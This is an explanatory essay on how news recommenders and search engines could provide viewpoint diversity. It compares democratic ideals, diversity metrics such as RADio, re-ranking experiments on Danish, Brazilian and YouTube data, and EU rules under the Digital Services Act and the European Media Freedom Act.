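Suppose a reader supports the bill to halve immigration, as 80% of the public do, but mostly reads about football and house prices. Her news app has five slots to fill.

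| Ideal | What might fill the five places | For and against the bill | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | A short report on the bill, an article on how it would ease the housing shortage, one on house prices and two on football | 1 for, 0 against | Whatever she prefers |
| Participatory | Two articles on protecting wages, two on housing and one on separated families, all with background and ways to get involved | 4 for, 1 against | Engaging, sometimes emotional |
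| Deliberative | A comparison of the main arguments, then one article each on wages, housing, staff shortages and separated families | 2 for, 2 against | Calm and impartial |
| Critical | First-hand accounts by a mother separated from her children, a cleaner on a temporary visa, a refugee, a farm worker without papers and a low-paid citizen who blames immigration for his wages | 1 for, 4 against | Personal, sometimes angry |

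A longer list wouldn't remove the conflict, because the ideals require articles in different proportions. The liberal list also has few articles about the bill, while the other three lists contain only articles about it. An article that rouses supporters to march could serve participation well but disrupt the calm that deliberation needs.

A service can avoid some of these conflicts by using different parts of the page for different purposes, though the top of the front page still can't be both proportional and equal. Helberger suggests that the front page could offer everyone a diverse selection while the recommender adds background reading. The balance could also shift towards politics before an election.

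Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider no model inherently better than another and would let each media company choose one that suits its mission. That seems reasonable for one newspaper among many, since a reader who dislikes its choice can buy another. It is less satisfactory for a platform that most of a country uses, because its owner would be choosing for millions of people who hold a different ideal. Helberger's suggestion that pluralism could include a variety of recommenders fits that situation better.

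### Hearing objections from people who believe them

Some reasons for diversity don't depend on a theory of democracy. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion people reject may be wholly or partly true. Even if that opinion is entirely false, he argued, people who never hear their own view challenged hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.

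Mill thought people needed to hear objections to their views from those who believe them, and in their most persuasive form. Hearing them from their own teachers, along with the teachers' answers, was not enough. If a recommender applied this test, a column by a supporter of the migration bill summarising her opponents' case would fail, as would many balanced overviews by a single reporter. An insulting post by a sincere opponent would also fail, because it wouldn't make the case persuasively. The cross-cutting share gives that post as much weight as the best article on the other side, so it is a poor measure of whether readers get what Mill wanted.

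### Missing voices and distrusted voices

Mill's argument depends on people taking objections seriously when they hear them. People in what Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* calls an echo chamber might not, because they have learned to distrust outside voices. Nguyen distinguishes this from an epistemic bubble, where people don't hear other voices because their sources omit them, perhaps by accident. This definition of "echo chamber" is narrower than the usual one, which can include a group whose members only ever hear each other but have no particular distrust of outsiders.

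In Nguyen's example of a bubble, someone gets all their news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. That person learns about the New York art scene but could miss that their country is sliding into fascism. Agreement within the bubble can also make people too confident. If someone picks friends who like a certain diet because they like it, those friends' agreement that it is the best diet is hardly independent evidence.

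Nguyen thinks that exposure to the missing information can burst a bubble, but that exposure alone is useless against an echo chamber and may even strengthen it. Leaders can prepare their followers by predicting what outsiders will say. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 50% chance that her leader is honest. The leader predicts that newspapers will call the group's claims false. She puts the chance of this at 90% if the leader is honest and 60% if he isn't. When the newspapers do call the claims false, her confidence in him should rise to

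0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

Her mistake is to underestimate how often newspapers would reject a false claim. If she put that chance at 90% too, their criticism would leave her confidence at 50%.

This distinction limits what studies of exposure can show. Flaxman and colleagues found that people read more from the opposing side through social media. Nguyen objects that this is evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers. The objection is correct if "echo chamber" means a pattern of distrust, because browsing records don't show whether people believed what they read.

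The evidence that exposure backfires is weaker. Nguyen relies mainly on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of conservative media, specifically the radio host Rush Limbaugh and Fox News. But when Broockman and Kalla paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, the exposure apparently weakened their trust in Fox, though it didn't build trust in CNN. People deep in an echo chamber would probably have turned the offer down, so Nguyen could still be right about them.

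Nguyen's remedy is to rebuild trust. He describes Derek Black, who grew up as a prominent young white nationalist and began to leave the movement after a Jewish fellow student repeatedly invited him to Shabbat dinner. No recommender can rebuild trust in this way, but it could look for opponents whom a reader has some reason to trust. For our reader, a builder who can't find enough staff might be more convincing than a newspaper she despises. He would also meet Mill's requirement, since he believes what he says.

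A recommender can't simply treat distrust as a fault to correct. Nguyen points out that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the rise of the Nazi party would have been right to distrust most people around them. Distinguishing that person from a cult member requires knowing which side is telling the truth.

### Hearing both sides and taking part

Even when people do listen to the other side, doing so may make them less politically active. *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (Mutz, 2002) used American surveys from the 1992 and 1996 elections that asked people about those they talked to. People whose contacts disagreed with them more were less likely to vote. In the 1992 data, they also chose a candidate later and did less campaigning, such as donating money or putting up signs. If disagreement causes these differences, a recommender that serves deliberation could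 reduce participation.

Mutz tested two explanations. People who hear both sides may become unsure which they prefer, or they may avoid politics to keep the peace with friends. Adjusting for mixed feelings about the candidates usually weakened the link only slightly, which suggests that the wish to keep the peace matters as well. If so, recommenders that show people opposing views may be less likely to discourage them from taking part in politics, because reading an opponent's article doesn't put a friendship at risk.

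In *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, Mutz (2025) repeated the 1996 survey questions before the 2020 election. People named an average of 2.01 political contacts, up from 1.66 in 1996, and almost all the growth came from contacts who agreed with them. People with more like-minded contacts were more likely to vote but less tolerant, meaning less willing to uphold the civil liberties of groups they disliked. The number of opposing contacts made no clear difference to whether people voted.

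The two ideals therefore still conflict, but the reason seems to be how many allies people talk to rather than how many opponents. A recommender might be able to add opposing articles without discouraging anyone if it kept the like-minded ones, but in a list of five, each added article replaces another.

These findings are a weak basis for designing a feed. Only 2% of the contacts in 2020 came from social media or other online sources. The later study did not test causation, so intolerant people may simply prefer like-minded company. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Cross-Cutting Exposure on Political Participation*, which combined results from 48 studies, found no overall relationship between cross-cutting exposure and participation. Deliberation and participation may conflict, but designers shouldn't assume that they always do.

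### Paternalism and the lack of a neutral ranking

Three of the four ideals involve showing people things they did not choose, such as articles about immigration for a football fan. Those people might reasonably ask what entitles a company to decide what they need to read.

People often reply, correctly, that no ranking is neutral. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. But the fact that a company can't avoid influencing its users doesn't make every influence acceptable. It has to show items in some order, but that doesn't entitle it to leave out the ones it thinks are bad for users.

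Another reply is that the purpose isn't always paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, but the migration bill will also affect families waiting to be reunited, who have an interest in voters hearing their case. Chen (2025) points out in *Pluralism and Listeners’ Choices Online* that speakers have an interest too. If people can filter out everything they don't want to hear, it becomes hard for anyone to persuade them. These interests justify making opposing views easy to find, but they don't obviously justify forcing anyone to read them.

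Chen imagines a platform called Balanced Social Media. It flags doubtful claims and links to sources that dispute them. If a user reads, say, ten stories in a row from one political side, it inserts one from the other. Users can't turn this off, but the platform explains it when they sign up, and they can leave. In a milder version, the platform only notifies users that their reading has been one-sided and offers them something different.

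Consent matters here, but its strength depends on the platform. Nobody has to join a small new platform. Chen notes that people stay on large platforms they dislike because everyone they know is there. Their continued use is therefore weak evidence that they accept the rules, so a dominant platform has more reason to offer the milder version, or at least a way to turn the feature off.

### False balance and the range of acceptable views

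Giving opposing views equal space works badly for questions that the evidence has settled. A search engine that showed five articles claiming that vaccines cause autism and five denying it would suggest that experts are evenly divided. Deliberative democrats can reply that they want equal space for competing reasons about what to do, not for every factual claim.

Mill's position also supports false balance less than one might expect. He accepted that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, but thought that in science people still need to know why the rival explanation fails. One good article that presents that explanation and answers it can meet much of that need.

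Deciding what counts as settled is harder. In March 2020, the World Health Organization stated flatly that Covid-19 was not airborne, and it later changed its position. A recommender that had hidden every dissenting view would have hidden some correct ones. It would have been safer to rank the official position first, keep serious scientific criticism accessible, and demote unsupported claims.

Evidence cannot settle which moral and political views to include. Participatory democrats want to include all "significant" interests, so someone has to decide which are significant. Critical theorists want to favour marginalised voices, but a white nationalist may also complain that the media ignore him. Critical theorists can answer that "marginalised" means lacking social power, not holding unpopular opinions. That answer handles his case fairly well, but it helps less with poor rural voters who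 hold a majority view on migration and have little influence on anything else.

Whoever sets these boundaries gains power. A law requiring balanced feeds would need an official definition of balance, and a government could write one that favoured itself. Without such a law, a few executives set the boundaries. In the United States, the courts may limit such laws. Chen quotes the majority opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court compared major platforms to editors and described a curated feed as a "distinctive expressive offering".

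Users could also choose from independent software that ranks the same platform's posts in different ways. This would spread power over ranking more widely, which liberals want, but Chen worries that it would split the public further. It would also do little for the common agenda that deliberative democrats want. Publishing the ranking criteria doesn't remove anyone's power, but it lets outsiders show when a company has broken its own rules.

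### Search engines as conduits, editors and advisers

Many different lists could serve someone who opens a feed, because they haven't asked for anything in particular. A searcher has asked a question, so a result that adds variety without answering it wastes their time, and a wrong answer may harm them. Relevance and accuracy therefore limit how much diversity a search engine should offer.

How strict these limits are depends partly on what a search engine is for. Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* compares three views of this. Suppose a website that criticises the migration bill drops from the first page of results to the fifth.

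- If the search engine is a conduit, it should carry websites' speech neutrally, as a telephone company carries calls. The site's owner may have a complaint.
- If it is an editor, its ranking expresses its own opinion. The owner has no more right to a place than a writer whose article a newspaper turns down.
- If it is an adviser, it should help users find what they are looking for. What matters is whether the company believed that the change would help them.

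Only a few sites can appear at the top, which is a problem for the conduit view. *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), also by Grimmelmann, argues that rules guaranteeing speakers access make some sense for services that deliver or host speech but little for services that select it, because people use those services to narrow down what is available.

The editor view protects search engines from governments that want to dictate results, but also protects search engines that may be serving a government. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a lawsuit in which New York residents alleged that the Chinese search engine Baidu had removed their pro-democracy websites from its American results at the Chinese government's request. A federal court accepted Baidu's argument that its choices about what to list were protected speech.

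Grimmelmann prefers the adviser view. Users have such different goals that no ranking is correct for everyone, so he would not let regulators intervene merely because they disagree with the results. He would let them intervene if a company deliberately misled users about which results it considered relevant. The adviser view seems the best of the three for judging diversity because it starts from what the searcher needs. It also suits AI answers, where the search engine generates the advice itself.

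Grimmelmann's test still leaves open whether a loyal adviser should give people what they want or what would serve them best. Good doctors, for example, mention risks that their patients didn't ask about. If a search company thinks an opposing article would help the user understand an issue, it can honestly rank that article highly. If it thinks the user will find the article irrelevant but adds it for the good of democracy, the test would require it at least to say so. Liberals and deliberative democrats would therefore still disagree, but about what loyalty to the user requires.

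### Three queries

Suppose a parent searches for "is the MMR vaccine safe" (MMR stands for measles, mumps and rubella). The main question is factual. The vaccine can cause a fever, occasionally a seizure brought on by fever and very rarely a severe allergic reaction, and large studies have found no link with autism. Splitting the results evenly between supporters and opponents would mislead the parent. Varying the results by circumstance would help more, since doctors don't give this vaccine to pregnant women or people with severely weakened immune systems.

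Mill would want one of the results to explain where the autism claim came from and why it failed. If the parent distrusts health agencies, Nguyen's argument suggests also varying who gives the answer, for instance by including a parent who used to oppose vaccines. These results would all agree about safety, so the page would score low on a measure of viewpoint diversity. For the query "Should the MMR vaccine be compulsory", though, the page should include good arguments from both sides, because the answer depends on weighing parents' freedom against other children's health.

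A search for "abortion law" could mean at least two things. Someone who is pregnant probably wants to know what the law allows where she lives, up to which week, and where to get help. Her results should be accurate, current and specific to her location, and an opinion column would get in the way. Opponents of abortion may sincerely believe that she would decide differently if she heard from them. Chen gives them as one example of speakers who want to reach an unwilling audience. On the adviser view, their belief doesn't entitle them to appear in the results for a legal question, and they certainly shouldn't get there by posing as a clinic.

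A student with the same query may want to know what the law should be. Medical evidence can't settle that, so the deliberative case for giving both sides equal room is strong. Under the critical ideal, the results should also include people who may have gone unheard, such as women whom the law has prevented from having an abortion and disabled people who object to abortion on grounds of disability. They don't all support the same law, and a count of the two sides wouldn't show whether they were included. Since the query is ambiguous, the search engine could put the current law first, followed by a clearly labelled group of results about the debate.

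A search for a tax proposal can raise questions of fact, forecasting and values. Suppose a party proposes an annual tax of 1% on wealth above 10 million, in a country with 1 trillion of such wealth. The proposal's contents are a matter of fact, and the best source for them is the document itself. The revenue has to be forecast, because it depends on how people respond to the tax. If nobody avoids it, it raises 10 billion a year. If a fifth of the wealth leaves the country or is hidden, it raises 8 billion, and if half does, 5 billion. Whether it is fair to tax wealth that people have already paid income tax on is a question of values.

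For forecasting how much the tax would raise, search results from five political parties may be less useful than three estimates with different assumptions about tax avoidance, because all five parties could be quoting the same estimate. The parties' arguments matter more for judging whether the tax is fair. If an AI answer gives "about 8 billion" as the only estimate, it relies on one assumption about avoidance and leaves out the alternatives, even if it also quotes every party.

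## Measuring and building for a chosen kind of diversity

An organisation that has chosen an ideal still has to turn it into something software can calculate. An editor can use judgement to give the main arguments equal room, but a recommender needs a list of those arguments, a label for each article and a measure of how far its selection is from equal.

### Five measures

In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five such numbers:

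- Calibration is the distance between the mix of articles recommended to a reader and the mix that person has read before. It can cover topics or how difficult the articles are. A perfect match scores 0.
- Fragmentation is how little the news stories recommended to different readers overlap. It is 0 if everyone gets the same stories in the same order and 1 if no two readers share any. Two articles about one event count as the same story, even if they take different sides.
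- Activation is how emotional the recommended articles are compared with everything available. Software scores each article's sentiment from −1 to 1, and the measure ignores the sign. If the average strength is 0.6 in the list and 0.4 in the pool of available articles, activation is half the difference, 0.1.
- Representation is the distance between the mix of opinions in the recommendations and a target mix.
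- Alternative voices is how prominent people from minority groups are in the recommendations, given how often they appear in the pool.

Suppose the pool mentions people from minority groups 100 times and other people 400 times, while a list mentions them 5 and 10 times. The alternative voices score is (5 ÷ 100) ÷ (10 ÷ 400) = 2, so the list favours minority voices by a factor of two. (The paper's written explanation of scores above 1 has this backwards.)

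The table shows what each democratic ideal asks for. A dash means that it makes no particular demand.

| Ideal | Match with the reader's usual topics | Match with the reader's usual difficulty | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | Close | Close | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | Loose | Close | Low | Medium | In proportion | Medium |
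| Deliberative | – | – | Low | Low | Equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | – | High | Inverse | High |

The alternative voices measure is probably the hardest to calculate. No software reliably identifies who belongs to a minority, and guessing gender or ethnicity from names misclassifies many people. The measure also doesn't account for how an article treats the people it mentions, so a list full of crime reports naming immigrants would score well. The activation measure is based on the assumption that emotional articles move readers to act, but anger can also make people withdraw. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge these problems and offer the measures as a starting point.

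### RADio: one formula for all five

The original scores were hard to compare because calibration had no upper limit, activation could be negative, and only fragmentation took account of the order of a list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) puts the measures on one scale by expressing each as a distance between two distributions. One describes the recommendations, for example the share of articles with each frame, and the other describes what they are compared with, which can be the whole pool of articles, the reader's history or other readers' recommendations.

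The distance comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the comparison, Q is the list, M is the average of the two and H is entropy, then

JS = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] ÷ 2

Suppose half the articles in a pool have an economic frame and half have a fairness frame, while a reader's list is 80% economic and 20% fairness. The average of the two distributions is 65% and 35%, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits. The pool's entropy is 1 bit and the list's is 0.722, so their mean is 0.861. The divergence is the difference, 0.934 − 0.861 = 0.073 bits. RADio uses the square root, 0.27, because it has the mathematical properties of a distance. This value ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common.

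The original calibration and representation measures used the older Kullback-Leibler divergence. For this example, it is 0.32 bits when measured from the pool to the list and 0.28 bits when measured from the list to the pool. It can also become infinite when a list leaves out a category.

RADio can also give articles less weight the further down the list they are (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). With this weighting, the distance between a ten-article list and the pool falls from 0.27 to 0.01 if the two fairness articles come first, and rises to 0.42 if they come last.

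### Why a score means little without an ideal

Whether 0.27 is good or bad depends on the kind of diversity wanted. If 80% of the reader's past reading had an economic frame, the list matches her history perfectly, which would satisfy a liberal. A deliberative democrat would compare the list with an equal split and count 0.27 as a failure.

The ideals can also imply different targets for the same pool, such as the ten articles on the migration bill, of which eight are for it and two against. The table shows how far three possible lists are from the participatory target (proportional shares of each view), the deliberative target (equal shares) and the critical target (inverse shares).

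| Articles for and against in the list | In proportion (80/20) | Equal (50/50) | Inverse (20/80) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% for, 20% against | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 50% for, 50% against | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20% for, 80% against | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, a longer version of the paper, warn that a high score means a large difference, which is not necessarily better. The score also doesn't show the direction of the difference. Suppose people from minority groups account for 20% of the mentions in a pool. A recommender that doubles their share gets a distance of 0.19, and one that drops them completely gets 0.33. Anyone who took the larger distance as a sign of more alternative voices would choose the recommender that leaves out these groups.

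Comparing a list with the pool also makes the pool's flaws part of the standard. If a newspaper never publishes the case for a policy, a recommender can match the newspaper's mix exactly and still leave that case out.

### Adjusting the ranking

Designers can build in diversity when a recommender picks candidate articles, scores them or puts them in order. They usually test the result offline, by having the new system rank articles from old click records. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that the system ranks an article the reader clicked on above one they didn't, which is 50% for random guessing.

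Re-ranking is the easiest method to add because it leaves the existing model alone. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, multiply each article's predicted chance of a click by

target share of its category ÷ current share of its category

Suppose crime gets 40% of a recommender's predicted clicks across all readers and politics gets 10%, and the editors want 20% for each. The method halves the prediction for every crime article and doubles it for every political one. If a reader has a 6% chance of clicking on a crime story and a 2% chance of clicking on a political one, the adjusted figures are 3% and 4%, so the political story ranks first. For a crime enthusiast whose chances are 20% and 2%, the adjusted figures are 10% and 4%, so the crime story still ranks first.

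Kruse and colleagues tried this on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, whose publisher employs two of the researchers. Moving towards the mix of categories editors had made available slightly improved the prediction of clicks, while moving towards equal shares for all categories generally made it worse. The editors' mix may have had an advantage because readers could click only on what editors had offered.

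The method brought the mix across the whole audience closer to the editors' target, but individual readers' lists moved only slightly closer. Their average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target fell from 3.8 to 3.4 at best, while an older method that builds each list to fit the target reduced it to 0.5. The new method might satisfy a publisher who cares about aggregate diversity, but one who cares about the diversity of each reader's list should prefer the older method.

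### Recommending unfamiliar frames

In the test of media frames by Dattawad and colleagues, the recommender lowered an article's score if its frame resembled those of articles the reader had clicked on. They used records from *Ekstra Bladet* and the Brazilian media company Globo. In the table, "distance" is the RADio distance between the frames in a reader's recommendations and those in their history.

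| | No adjustment | Moderate | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil: AUC | 78.1% | 75.2% | 66.8% |
| Brazil: distance | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Denmark: AUC | 61.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Denmark: distance | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

In Brazil, the moderate setting achieved about 70% of the strong setting's gain in distance with a quarter of the loss in predicted clicks. In Denmark, the strong setting did worse than the moderate one on both distance and predicted clicks. Danish readers also had less to gain, because they had already come across an average of 11.8 frames, compared with 3.8 for Brazilian readers. At the strong setting, recommendations included an average of 1.8 frames new to a Brazilian reader and 0.2 new to a Danish reader.

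These figures depend on software that often mislabels frames. It labelled the frame of half the Danish articles as either morality or fairness and equality, two of the frames it recognises worst. Varying the frames also tended to vary the news category, so a reader who wants several angles on migration might get an article on health instead.

### Random walks with a quota

*D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) uses random walks to find candidate articles to recommend. The software links each reader to the articles they have clicked on. A walk starts at one reader, moves to an article they have read, then to someone else who read it, then to another article that person read. Articles that many walks reach are good candidates. The software then searches these for 20 articles that together meet quotas set by an editor.

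In a test on the Danish records, the researchers set quotas for sentiment and for political parties. For example, 15% of each list had to mention only governing parties and their allies, 15% only opposition parties and 15% both. The lists met the quotas as closely as is possible with 20 articles per list. Fragmentation was lower than with the other recommenders, at 0.39 compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for the neural networks.

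The lower fragmentation may be partly due to a shortage of articles that mentioned both government and opposition parties. Only 0.4% of the articles in the data did. If that proportion held in the test pool of about 4,400, some 18 articles had to fill three places in every reader's list.

The test provides little evidence of how much the quotas reduce clicks. D-RDW's AUC was 55.4%, compared with 54.9% to 56.5% for the other models, but these figures measure how well each model predicts clicks before any quota is applied. Standard neural recommenders also met the party quotas when the researchers re-ranked their output. The clearest advantage of random walks was that they used less energy. Preparing them took about 3 watt-seconds, while training the neural networks took at least 327.

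### Choosing different candidates

Re-ranking can't add articles that an earlier step left out. If a reader's candidates include only one article against the migration bill, no ordering will show her two. Hardy, Padó and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing News Recommenders*, therefore change how the system picks candidates. Their model predicts the content, category, sentiment, political leaning and frame of the next article a reader would choose. It then reverses some of these predictions before searching for matching articles. Designers can set how many predictions to reverse and how often.

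The researchers scored each method from 0 to 1 on each ideal, based on how close the RADio measures came to the values they had set for that ideal. With four respects always reversed, the system scored 0.62 for the participatory ideal and 0.56 for the deliberative one. A much simpler method, which sorted all the articles into 50 clusters and picked from the clusters at random, scored higher on both, with 0.76 and 0.87. Hardy and colleagues argue that their system's advantage is that designers can adjust it towards any ideal without retraining it.

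The scores are doubtful measures of the ideals. The highest score for the critical ideal, which is supposed to challenge readers, went to a method that recommends whatever is most like their past reading. The measure of alternative voices used frames and didn't identify minority speakers. In one group of readers, the setting meant to serve the critical ideal increased the share of neutral articles and reduced the share of strongly positive and negative ones, although this ideal favours emotional writing. A large distance from the comparison counted as success, whatever its direction.

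Reversing more respects didn't always make the lists more varied, either. Always reversing three raised the average distance between items from 0.56 to 0.70, but always reversing all five raised it only to 0.59. With all five reversed, the articles were very unlike the reader's history but more like one another than with three reversed.

### How far offline tests predict reading

Hardy and colleagues' results also show why old click records can mislead. Their records came from Microsoft News, which had shown each reader a small selection of articles. The AUC was 50% for Microsoft's own selection and below 2% for every other method, including the one that chose articles similar to the reader's history. The test counted the other methods' articles as failures because readers had never seen them and so had no chance to click on them.

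Offline tests share this bias, but it is smaller when a new system only reorders articles that people saw, as in the frames test. Even then, the records can't show whether readers would get used to a more varied list or tire of it after a week. On the Dutch site NU.nl, one way of making recommendations more varied increased clicks from real readers, so the loss that offline tests often predict isn't inevitable.

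An offline test can therefore show fairly well whether a list meets its target, but it is a weak guide to whether people will read the list. Heitz and colleagues note that research on recommenders still rarely includes studies with real users.

### Steering YouTube or reminding its users

Most of these methods have a setting for how strongly to diversify, which a service could offer to users as a slider. This would respect users' choices but would only help those who used it. An experiment on YouTube compared changing what the recommender suggests with encouraging users to change their own habits.

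In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) had American YouTube users install a browser extension for four weeks. In the second and third weeks, the extension steered the recommender for one group by playing a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist ones and one from a right-leaning one. Another group saw banners about the benefits of news, with a button leading to YouTube's news section. A control group saw no change.

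| News as a share of videos | Recommender steered | Users reminded | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended, week 1 | 7.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Recommended, weeks 2–3 | 16.4% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Watched, week 1 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Watched, weeks 2–3 | 18.7% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

Steering the recommender led people to watch about one more news video per active day than the control group. In the week after the steering stopped, the difference was a quarter of a video. The reminders had no significant effect. Only 12.7% of the people who got them clicked the button, and most participants had already agreed that news was important, so few seem to have needed persuading by a banner.

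Steering also moved the average slant of recommended news and politics videos towards the centre. On a scale where negative numbers are left and positive ones right, the average went from 0.35 to 0.24 for very conservative users and from −0.13 to −0.02 for very liberal ones. These comparisons over time are weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group. An average nearer the centre could also come from more centrist videos, which made up half of those played. Users generally still chose videos closer to their own side than the ones YouTube recommended.

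The extra news had no detectable effect on political participation, polarisation or the accuracy of people's beliefs. It didn't make people use YouTube less, which matters because YouTube earns money from their attention. Yu and colleagues analysed only 1,188 of the 2,142 people they recruited, mostly because the others removed the extension or watched too little, but the dropout rates were similar across the groups.

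The experiment shows that a recommender can change what people watch when a reminder doesn't. But six hidden news videos an hour is a much stronger intervention than a banner, so the result doesn't show that users' choices matter less in general.

### What European law requires

No law in the European Union specifies which kind of diversity platforms should aim for. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, mostly regulates how platforms explain their recommendations, what choices they give users and how they manage risks.

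Under the Act, all but the smallest platforms must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommenders and why. A company can meet this duty by listing signals such as past likes and viewing time, but users wouldn't learn from the list what range of views they end up seeing.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling (analysing personal data to infer things such as a person's interests). They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to media freedom and pluralism. The Act does not specify how to measure pluralism, so a company could choose a measure that makes its ranking look good, such as the number of outlets shown, and ignore the range of arguments. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine companies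 up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

A Dutch case tested the right to a feed without profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made such a feed hard to find and returned users to the profiled one when they reopened the app. On 2 October 2025, shortly before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for users in the Netherlands and to remember their choice. Meta had two weeks to comply or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The company said it would appeal, arguing that the European Commission and regulators, not national courts, should handle such questions.

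The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, mainly protects the supply of news. It gives people a right to a plurality of editorially independent media and requires governments to consider pluralism when media companies merge. Very large platforms must normally give a recognised news outlet their reasons and 24 hours to reply before they remove or restrict its content for breaking their terms. These rules don't guarantee an outlet an audience, because a platform's ordinary ranking can still score its posts so low that almost nobody sees them.

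### Is a feed without profiling more diverse?

The effect of removing the profile depends on what replaces it, which the Digital Services Act leaves to the company. If everyone gets the same list of popular posts, fragmentation is 0, as participatory and deliberative democrats would like. But aggregate diversity is then as low as it can be for a list of that length, and the range of views depends on which posts are popular.

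A chronological feed isn't reliably more diverse either. In the field experiments, it showed Facebook users more content from politically mixed sources but showed Democrats on X a smaller share of conservative posts. It can also still reflect past profiling through the accounts people follow.

A recommender needs a profile of the reader to provide some kinds of diversity. It can't offer her new arguments without a record of those she has already seen, or match an article's difficulty to her knowledge without an estimate of that knowledge. A feed without profiling gives her more privacy and control, which liberals value, but it can't do either of these things. It could still give each side equal space by showing everyone the same balanced list, though the Act doesn't require that.
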